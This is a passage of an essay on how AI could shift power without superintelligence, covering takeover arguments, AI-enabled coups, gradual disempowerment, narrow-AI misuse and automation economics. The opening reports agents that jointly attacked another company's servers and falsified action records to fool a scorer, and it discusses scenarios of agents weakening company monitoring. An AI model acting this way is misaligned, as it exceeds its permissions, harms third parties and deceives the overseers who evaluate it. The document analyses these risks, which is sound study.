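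Nobody gave these agents a common goal, which is the important finding for Karnofsky's argument. They had separate tasks, but a shared obstacle was enough to get hundreds of them to cooperate, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Together they did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. They were not superintelligent, so large-scale coordination does not require superintelligence. But the conditions favoured coordination, since the agents shared hardware, faced similar problems and ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

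The incident is not evidence that the agents could have taken over. Human criminals regularly break into companies' servers without coming to power. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, and they depended throughout on OpenAI's computers and electricity. Their part in the attack ended when their runs did. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they did falsify some records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer. A takeover would require a group of agents to hide from people who were looking for them, survive attempts to shut them down and gain control over things that people need.

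Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months the best agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might recruit later models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take charge of AI development as people hand over more and more work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

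Her percentage is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to ruling the world. She bases it on how much more ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents had become, but the remaining steps require different things, such as agents going undetected for months and a government depending on AI it can't replace. Her scenario requires AI to keep improving quickly and people to keep giving it more control after a very public warning, but it doesn't require infinite or even faster-than-exponential growth.

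### If others also have AI

A million human-level AI systems would have a great advantage over a world without AI, but a much smaller one if banks, police forces and armies also had millions of them. Grace (2022) similarly argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that we should compare an AI agent with a person who has the best available AI tools, not with a person working unaided. An agent might be quicker in a fast exchange, but the time a person loses by switching between tools hardly matters in a task that takes months.

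Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AI systems on both sides join forces against people. Suppose the defenders have nine AI workers for every one that has gone rogue. If a fraction *x* of the defenders' workers change sides, the rogue side has 1 + 9*x* workers and the defenders have 9 − 9*x*. The two sides are equal in number when *x* is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If fewer change sides, the defenders keep their advantage, assuming only numbers matter.

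So the dispute is largely about how likely AI systems are to side with each other. Agents based on two different models took part in the July incident, though Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Both models came from OpenAI and the agents were taking the same test, so the incident doesn't show that Google's systems would join OpenAI's in a revolt. But if most of the world's organisations bought their AI from the same two or three companies, a flaw in one model could affect attackers and defenders alike. Defenders would be safer using several unrelated models, and simple tools with no goals of their own where those were good enough.

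### Bodies, factories and power stations

AI systems that controlled thousands of servers would still need people to repair the servers, generate electricity and make new chips. Karnofsky answers that the AI systems could hire or deceive people, or operate robots. That may be enough for a few months, but making modern chips depends on suppliers in many countries, and most of those suppliers would have to keep operating for a long time.

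Depending on human workers would not make an AI takeover impossible, since human rulers depend on them too. No dictator can run the power stations alone, yet many dictatorships have lasted for decades because enough people obeyed. But an AI regime would have to rule people rather than get rid of them, and widespread refusal to cooperate might defeat it. This dependence also makes a sudden victory less likely. As companies automate mines, factories and repairs for ordinary commercial reasons, people will lose some of this protection, and that could happen over decades without an intelligence explosion.

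### What extinction would require

A team at the research organisation RAND studied whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They looked only at whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

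They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought engineered pandemics and much more powerful greenhouse gases could cause extinction, but that this would be immensely difficult to achieve and could not happen by accident.

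According to Vermeer, AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed, with no people to support it

The team thought the attempt would fail without all four. None of the four strictly requires superintelligence, but the last would be very difficult for a population of programs that depends on power stations run by humans.

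The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone. It cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

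The distinction between control and extinction is right, because a system whose only goal was to rule would not need two items on RAND's list, the aim of causing extinction and the ability to survive without people. But the Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to a country whose army had already invaded and could occupy their cities. A threat from an AI system without soldiers, robots or human allies would be much weaker. RAND's second and third requirements, control of physical systems and help from people, therefore apply to a takeover too.

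### Grace's counterarguments

Many of Grace's objections concern AI that is somewhat more capable than the best human, and some of them don't affect an argument based on the number of AI systems. She starts from an idea close to Chollet's, that people owe most of their power to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect one AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

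That is a good reason to doubt that a single clever machine could take over, but Karnofsky doesn't claim that one could. If people get their power from organising in large numbers, then we should worry about AI systems doing the same. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. She also observes that elephants don't rule gnats and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. These observations suggest that individual intelligence brings less power than many people assume, but that hardly matters if the AI systems are no more intelligent than we are.

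Grace's points about money and rights are more damaging to Karnofsky's argument. AI systems usually don't receive wages or own property, and they can't vote. If a company runs a million copies, the company gets the income. More copies therefore give the owners more power, and the AI systems gain power only if they take it from the owners or the owners give it to them. Grace adds that employers will distrust workers whose goals they can't verify, and may prefer a person with simpler tools even when an AI agent is slightly better. Karnofsky's copies that earn money and buy more copies could describe how a business grows, but he needs a further step to show how the copies would rebel.

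She also asks how much of AI's work would go towards taking power. Suppose a tenth of the AI workers have goals of their own and can spend only 1 per cent of their time on them without people noticing. That is equivalent to 58 working full time on those goals if there are 58,000 workers, and 250,000 if there are 250 million, enough to staff a serious intelligence service. Nobody knows the real fractions, and they would probably change as soon as a system saw a good opportunity. But the calculation shows why judging the danger by the total number of AI systems could greatly exaggerate it, and why small fractions are not reassuring if the total is large enough.

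She also objects that very few goals make taking over the world worthwhile. For example, she would like some good romance, but world domination would be an extremely inefficient way to get it. AI systems might find domination easier than she would, but that doesn't make it their best option. This seems persuasive for modest goals, but it is less reassuring about a large group, because many systems with modest goals could each contribute a little to something none of them would attempt alone. The agents in July each had the modest goal of passing a test, and together they broke into another company.

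Grace also tests the argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, do things far beyond any individual's ability and care more about profit than human welfare, yet most people don't expect them to destroy humanity. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. Some agents also refused in July, but of the 533 that Wijk and colleagues counted on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Whether a corporation staffed by AI would still be safe depends on how often its workers refuse, which developers can measure and perhaps increase. Overall, Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

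### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the logic of the usual argument for AI risk. As they present it, the first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together, the premises suggest that a superintelligence could have a disastrous goal and that nobody could stop it.

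Müller and Cannon think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first needs general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means the general kind throughout, a superintelligence told to make paperclips might realise that turning the world into paperclips is foolish, so the second premise is doubtful. If it means the instrumental kind throughout, they see no reason to expect AI to surpass us in the way the first premise requires.

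Defenders of the usual argument can reply that Bostrom defines superintelligence only by performance, so a machine could write excellent essays about which goals are worth pursuing and still make paperclips. Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine has not really reflected on its goals. This is close to the old question in moral philosophy of whether someone can fully understand that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. The July transcripts are suggestive but don't settle the question, because some agents judged the attack unethical and stayed out, while others reached a similar judgement and joined in.

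An argument that doesn't assume a singularity avoids most of this dispute. It can rest on the claims that AI systems in large numbers may be as good as competent people at work that brings power, such as hacking, persuading and planning, and that some of them may pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Both claims use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, and neither requires any system to surpass people at everything. Müller and Cannon accept something close to this conclusion. They write that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, although they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence.

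Müller and Cannon could still object that human-level AI, by definition, does nearly all cognitive work, including some that involves judging goals, so a system good enough to advise a court or a ministry might come to question its own goals. Even if it did, that would not make it safe. People have the general intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe, and many have reflected on their goals and then seized power anyway.

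## How people could gain or lose power through AI that is not superintelligent

AI could also change who holds power without having any aims of its own. People who want power could use obedient systems to replace people who might refuse to help them. Even if nobody tried to seize power, governments and firms might gradually stop needing most of the public. A small group could do enormous harm with a system that is good at one dangerous task and mediocre at everything else.

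### Coups with obedient AI

Someone attempting a coup needs soldiers to occupy the parliament and officials who will turn up for work the next morning, and the attempt fails if too many of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
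- Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which an army might later adopt without knowing.
- The leaders of an AI project could keep for themselves systems that surpass human experts at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

Replacing people requires the least capability, because the AI only has to do their jobs competently. Soldiers are harder to replace than clerks, since a robot has to cope with stairs, mud and crowds. But a ruler may not need many robot soldiers, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

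AI agents could carry out some attacks without soldiers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

CBS News reported in September 2026 that two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Such a law would not prevent these coups, which need much less capable systems.

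Competition between AI owners is one check on power. If several companies and countries have similar systems, no single group can overpower the rest. This restrains the leaders of an AI project less when AI improves quickly, because a head start then gives them a larger advantage. Competition does much less to restrain a head of state, however fast AI improves. A president with a loyal AI army doesn't need better AI than Google has, because Google has no army. Competition would help mainly if the army bought its AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not give anyone control of the whole army.

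Courts and parliaments are another check, but a judge who declares a coup illegal relies on police officers to enforce the ruling. If AI does the police work, the ruling will be enforced only if the AI obeys the court rather than the ruler. Parliaments could require this obedience before they let a government replace its staff with AI, though faster AI progress would give them less time. The ruler would also take a risk, because AI systems that can keep one person in power without human help might be able to take power themselves.

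### A government office without officials

Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 people and replaces 950 of them with AI. A minister then illegally orders the office to stop payments to anyone who has protested against the government.

With its old staff, the office might have needed 200 people to carry out the order, including caseworkers, lawyers, programmers and supervisors. If each of *n* people independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

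| People whose help the minister needs | Nobody refuses, if 1% of people would | Nobody refuses, if 5% of people would |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% |

One refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the order, because the minister could give the work to someone else. But one person is enough to warn a court or a newspaper.

Real officials don't decide independently, and they often go along with orders. Australia's Robodebt scheme crudely averaged people's incomes to demand money from more than 400,000 benefit recipients, which required nothing we would now call AI. It ran from 2015 to 2019, although government lawyers had warned before it began that the method had no legal basis. A human workforce can therefore protect people, but it won't always do so.

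Officials have legal as well as moral reasons to refuse. In the United States, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. Civil servants have a right to refuse them, though it isn't clear how far that right extends. Subordinates can also go to prison for what they do. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, calls this threat "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

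O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for loyal AI systems that obey the law only when doing so serves the person in charge. Nobody can imprison such systems, so they would not testify against that person in return for a lighter sentence, and that person might be able to erase their memories.

Copies of one model also tend to respond to an order in the same way, so 950 of them may offer little more protection against an illegal order than one. This could benefit the public if the model reliably refused illegal orders, because the whole office would then refuse, which almost never happens in a human office.

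The 50 remaining officials could still refuse, provided they noticed what was happening. If the office makes 20,000 decisions a day and each official can properly check 40, together they can check only a tenth of the decisions. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already called human review "untenable" because the department has lost so many staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which an AI agent refuses someone a benefit without legal grounds and nobody can show that any officer made the decision.

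Someone harmed by an AI official may have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an American prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly having his medicine withheld, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law does not count it as a person. If the state were also immune from such lawsuits, he might get nothing.

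### Whether the AI should refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to bar AI systems from certain government jobs unless their developers can show that the systems rigorously follow the law. They are sceptical of keeping AI out of government altogether, because AI could improve public services, governments may need it to supervise other AI, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals.

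At least one developer already asks its AI to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, compares this refusal to the right of conscientious objection, which people normally grant to soldiers, doctors and pharmacists.

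A company's constitution for its AI is a weak safeguard by itself, because the company can rewrite it and a government minister can buy a different model. An article in Lawfare also objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's was not written for that purpose.

The minister could also divide the order into steps that look harmless. One copy compiles a list of protesters for a "security review", another matches the names to benefit records, and a third suspends every account on a list it is given. No copy is given the whole plan. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often has limited context and can't always check what people tell it. Officials may also see only one step, but they can talk informally and compare what they know.

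The problem is harder if the minister gets the law changed first. A system that only followed the law would then stop the payments, while some human officials might still refuse on grounds of conscience. Anthropic asks Claude to keep in mind that laws may change in ways that allow harmful concentrations of power. But if Claude refuses for that reason, a private company's training partly determines when a government's workforce disobeys an elected minister. People who trust the company more than the minister may welcome this, but they can't vote on who runs the company.

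One advantage of AI over officials is that outsiders can test it before it starts work. Auditors could give the model thousands of unlawful orders, including orders split into parts, and count how often it complies, which they could not do with 950 officials. The test would be most useful if the office also kept a record that the minister couldn't alter and let the AI report suspicious orders to a court.

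No government appears to have gone as far as this imaginary office. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports that the Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent of the total, partly by using AI. The police and armed forces are exempt, and unions may resist the cuts. According to InternetUA's *ШІ замінить чиновників* (2026), the government will not set specific goals for using AI until early 2027.

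The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan to move at least half of federal services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. The effects in Abu Dhabi, one of the emirates, look modest so far. Khaleej Times' *'What changes on Monday morning?'* (2026) reports that AI lets the emirate's staff spend 280,000 hours a year on other work, equivalent to about 155 full-time jobs. The government does not claim to have eliminated any jobs.

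US federal agencies are mostly still experimenting with AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a survey, paid for by a software supplier, in which 15 per cent of federal technology executives said they had already deployed agents and 53 per cent said they were exploring or testing them. The company that supplies agents to the US tax authority says the agents will not make final decisions. If agencies keep to that rule, an official must still approve each decision, but officials with hundreds of cases may not read them.

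The speed of AI progress makes little difference to how a government office would work once AI had replaced its staff. A government that replaced officials with AI as they retired over 20 years could end up with the same office as one that replaced everybody in a single year. But the slower government would have much longer to write rules about unlawful orders and find out whether they worked.

### Losing influence without a coup

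People could also lose much of their power without anyone giving an unlawful order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

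A government funded by AI profits has been compared to a "rentier state", which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a state needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If a general strike stops a fifth of the taxes that come from people's work, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from those taxes loses 16 per cent of its income. A government that gets only 10 per cent from them, and the rest from AI companies, loses 2 per cent, so it has much less reason to negotiate.

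Firms would also need people less. A strike has little effect on a company that can run without the strikers, and a boycott has little effect on one that sells mainly to other automated companies.

For this to happen on a large scale, AI has to be roughly human-level, able to do most jobs well and cheaply. A coup requires a much narrower set of abilities, though people could lose influence in one industry or ministry long before AI could replace workers everywhere. This doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. Kulveit and colleagues also don't assume that AI systems disobey anyone or coordinate with each other.

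They think people might remain prosperous and keep voting, but elections might have less and less effect if politicians relied on AI to propose, write and explain laws. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

There are good reasons to doubt that people lose political power as soon as the economy stops needing them, since votes don't depend on work. Most pensioners don't have jobs, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their benefits. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But workers also support pensions because they expect to retire, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still needed Norwegians to staff its offices and army. We don't know whether democracy can survive when the state needs hardly anyone, because no country has yet been in that position.

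Voters could use their power to redistribute the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes people dependent on the state just as the state is coming to depend on them less. A government could threaten to withhold payments from its critics, as the minister did in the benefits office. How strong this objection is depends on how the redistribution works. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would be harder to threaten than those who relied on a payment the government set each year.

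Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, the state and culture will keep each other in check, because each can influence the others for harm as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Competition makes it harder for one group to seize power, but it makes this problem worse, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

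Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may strike, form parties or sabotage machines. They may also bring about what they expect by acting early, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society a "social singularity" when people bring it about because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one is coming.

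He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. But conflict could lead people to either gain or lose power. A mass movement might win lasting rights over AI, or a government might use the unrest as a reason to put AI in charge of the police.

Slow and fast AI progress each make resistance easier in one way and harder in another. Slow change gives unions, parties and courts time to organise, but each step may be too small to provoke opposition. If a third of office workers lost their jobs in two years, everyone would notice, but laws and institutions might not adapt in time.

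Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, but few people had worked on the problem when they wrote, so a plan may still be possible.

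### Small groups with narrow AI

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI system with expertise in a single field could be enough to cause a disaster. A malicious biologist could use a model that knows only biology to develop a new weapon, and a criminal could use one good only at hacking to attack many targets.

Part of our safety comes from how few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a huge scale. Suppose 1,000 people would release a deadly virus if they could, and one in 10,000 of them is able to. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.1. If AI raised the share who are able to one in 100, the expected number would be 10. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how the danger can grow a hundredfold without anyone becoming more malicious.

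In biology, physical work limits how much AI can help. If growing and handling a virus succeeds only one time in 100, perfect advice on every other step can't raise the overall chance above 1 per cent. In the 2025 trial with novices, access to AI did not clearly help them complete the core laboratory tasks. This result is less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only a piece of knowledge. Attacks on computers need no laboratory, and an attacker can reuse a working program with almost no extra effort.

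An attack that uses narrow AI requires only one strong ability, so it could come well before human-level AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. If he is right, people have more time to prepare for losing their jobs and influence, but not necessarily for such an attack.

The main counterargument is that defenders can use the same AI. A software company can use a model to find and fix security flaws, and it can start before criminals do if the model's developer gives it access first. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many hospitals and water companies are slow to update their software. Defending against a biological virus takes even longer, because people have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

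This counterargument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose that, at the current pace, criminals can get any new AI ability from a freely available model a year after it first appears. A hospital that needs three months to secure its systems then has plenty of time. If progress becomes ten times as fast and criminals remain behind by the same amount of progress, the hospital has only about five weeks.

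Most groups that caused such harm would not come to rule anything, though they might blackmail a government. The response to an attack could still affect who holds power. A government that monitored everyone's use of AI to find the next attacker could use the same records to find its political opponents.

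## Economic disruption without a singularity

If governments and firms need people's work less, people will lose income as well as influence. Economists disagree widely about how far this will go. One forecast is that AI will add about a twentieth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, while other economists think it could make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement comes from having different kinds of AI in mind.

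Part of it also comes from mixing up three outcomes:

- Displacement: machines take over work, and the people who did it lose their jobs or employers stop hiring new ones.
- A lower labour share: wages make up less of a country's income, while profits, interest and rent make up more.
- Explosive growth: output grows about ten times as fast as it does today, or roughly 30 per cent a year, so that it doubles in under three years instead of about 23.

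Displacement and a lower labour share don't require superintelligence, or even AI. Automatic switchboards replaced telephone operators, and the American labour share fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before chatbots were widely used. Displacement, a lower labour share and lower wages can also each happen without the others. For example, labour's share falls while wages rise if profits rise faster.

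### Which tasks machines take over

Economists usually study automation with a task model. They treat production as a set of tasks and assume that a firm gives each task to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply to an acceptable standard. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, or $3 per invoice. An AI system costs 20 cents per invoice but leaves one in ten for the clerk, so the average cost is 50 cents. The firm will probably switch, even though the system can't handle every invoice and may be no better than the clerk at the rest.

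The firm now needs only a tenth as much clerk time per invoice. If it has the same number of invoices, nine clerks in ten must find other work. If lower prices bring in ten times as many invoices, it needs as many clerks as before. Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than very good AI. The worst case for the clerks is a system that costs $2.90 an invoice, because it would still replace them, but a saving of 3 per cent would attract hardly any new business.

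The same two effects determine what happens to wages across an economy. If automation reduces labour's share of income from 60 to 50 per cent, total wages still rise provided output grows by more than 20 per cent. People may also find new tasks that machines can't do, as they have after earlier waves of automation. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, doubts that anyone yet knows what those tasks will be.

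### The slowest tasks

Suppose a product requires 100 one-hour tasks. If AI makes 80 of them instant, 20 hours of work remain, so the same people can make five times as many products. If it makes 95 of them instant, they can make 20 times as many. This calculation applies Amdahl's law to human work.

In this example no task can replace another. Economists measure how easily one can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero if people need things in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as they become more interchangeable. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the tasks and multiplies the output of each by *m*, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Total output, compared with before, is then

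[*s* × *m*^(1 − 1/*σ*) + (1 − *s*)^(1/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

If *σ* is below 1, the exponent on *m* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as AI gets faster, and the tasks left to people set the limit. If *σ* is above 1, the first term grows without bound. The table gives the result when AI does 80 per cent of tasks, using limiting values where *σ* is exactly 0 or 1.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output if *m* is 100 | Output if *m* is 10,000 | Highest possible output |
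|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 8.5 times | 8.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 25 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 55 times | 2,200 times | No maximum |
| 2 | 71 times | 6,500 times | No maximum |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, fully automating some of them produces only a finite gain. The last few tasks to be automated then matter most. With an elasticity of substitution of zero, going from 95 to 99 per cent automation raises the maximum gain from 20-fold to 100-fold, and at 100 per cent unautomated tasks no longer set a limit. Elasticities probably also rise over time, as people learn to do without whatever remains expensive. Cheap video calls replaced some business trips, for example, but substitution has limits, since cheap legal advice can't replace a hospital bed.

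Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such bottlenecks in software, where firms use AI most heavily. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Using all of them raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but raised the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50 per cent and releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30 per cent.

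They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, such as reviewing code. They also found that the number of new apps had risen moderately in four large app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps any more than before. So even if AI removed the bottleneck in reviewing code, finding users might be the next one.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in activity between the two groups beforehand, which makes this less likely. They could not measure software quality directly, and they did not cover programs that companies write for their own use. An elasticity for software also does not necessarily hold for the whole economy.

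### What happens to wages

Bottlenecks that hold back growth can protect workers, because the tasks only people can do become more valuable when everything else is cheap. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as the machines that do the automated tasks.

As an example of this race, suppose *σ* is 0.5 and machines are as productive as people at the tasks they can do. A machine capacity of 4 means machines can do four times as much work as the country's workforce. Output and wages are both 1 when there are no machines.

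| Tasks machines can do | Machine capacity | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 | 6% |

If machines can do 80 per cent of tasks but their number stays the same, output rises by more than half and wages fall by about 60 per cent, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. If the number of machines then quadruples, wages rise well above their starting level. But once machines can do every task, no work is left that only people can do, and a person earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. Wages collapse while output reaches its highest level in the table, even though no machine is better than a person at any task.

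According to Korinek and Suh, wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human work can get and machines reach it, but wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for the current machines. They also find that scarce resources in fixed supply, such as land, could make a fall in wages worse.

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four scenarios from this work. In one, output keeps growing at about 2 per cent a year. In another, machines can do all human work within 20 years, and in an aggressive version of that scenario they can do it sooner. In the fourth, wages fall as low as the return to capital but eventually start growing again. So even a steep fall in wages wouldn't by itself show that human work was about to become permanently worthless.

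Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, without which growth can continue. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated". People could therefore still have jobs even though growth would no longer depend on their work.

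In Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose matching a worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. A single H100 chip can do roughly that many, so if one rents for $2 an hour, an employer would have no reason to pay a person much more than $2 an hour. If matching the worker takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the equivalent wage is $200 an hour. The rent could also rise if people found more valuable uses for the chips.

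Labour's share of income approaches zero in this model because output keeps growing with computing power. That share can fall without wages falling. If total wages stayed at $15 trillion while national income grew from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, labour's share would fall from 50 to 5 per cent. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) point out in their *Discussion* of the paper that these predictions apply to a world with abundant computing resources as well as AGI.

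Restrepo's AGI is also broader than human-level AI, which covers only cognitive work. An economy with human-level AI but robots that are bad at physical work would still need nurses and plumbers. Their pay might rise because their skills were scarce, or fall because millions of former office workers had retrained for these jobs.

### From a fraction of a per cent to 30 per cent a year

Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts of growth, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the gain in productivity as

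share of tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks.

For example, if AI reduces costs by 15 per cent in tasks that make up 4.4 per cent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.66 per cent, the most Daron Acemoglu expected over ten years. MIT reports that he expected GDP to rise by more, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the same period, because firms would also invest in new equipment. Dylan Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts this with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7 per cent increase in world GDP over ten years, which is still less than 0.7 percentage points a year.

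Acemoglu's estimate was early and relied on existing studies of how much AI helped with particular tasks. The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* examines why he differed so much from other economists and reviews the channels he considered, such as AI taking over simple writing and translation or making people better at their other tasks. His formula would probably give a much larger number for today's AI. If AI halved costs in 40 per cent of the economy, the gain would be 20 per cent, about 30 times his figure. Spread over ten years, that is still less than 2 per cent a year, and the method is only approximate for changes this large. Making existing tasks cheaper raises output once, so sustained growth of 30 per cent would need another source.

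Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered what that could be in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Today an economy can build more factories but can't manufacture more workers to run them. If AI could broadly replace human labour, firms could manufacture both. Suppose every dollar's worth of AI workers and equipment produced a dollar of output a year, a tenth of them wore out annually, and people reinvested 40 per cent of output. The economy would grow by

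0.40 × 1 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 per cent a year.

This growth is exponential, so it isn't a singularity, and the AI workers in the example never improve. If some of them did research, growth could become even faster through the feedback loop that Good described.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed objections such as regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. The assumption that machines can replace people almost everywhere is a strong one. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the tasks and nothing could replace those tasks, output could rise 20-fold and then stop growing. At 30 per cent growth a year, it would reach that limit in less than 12 years.

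In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the American economy grows by a little over 9 per cent a year, which is far faster than anything Acemoglu expected but less than a third of the explosive rate.

### How fast firms adopt AI

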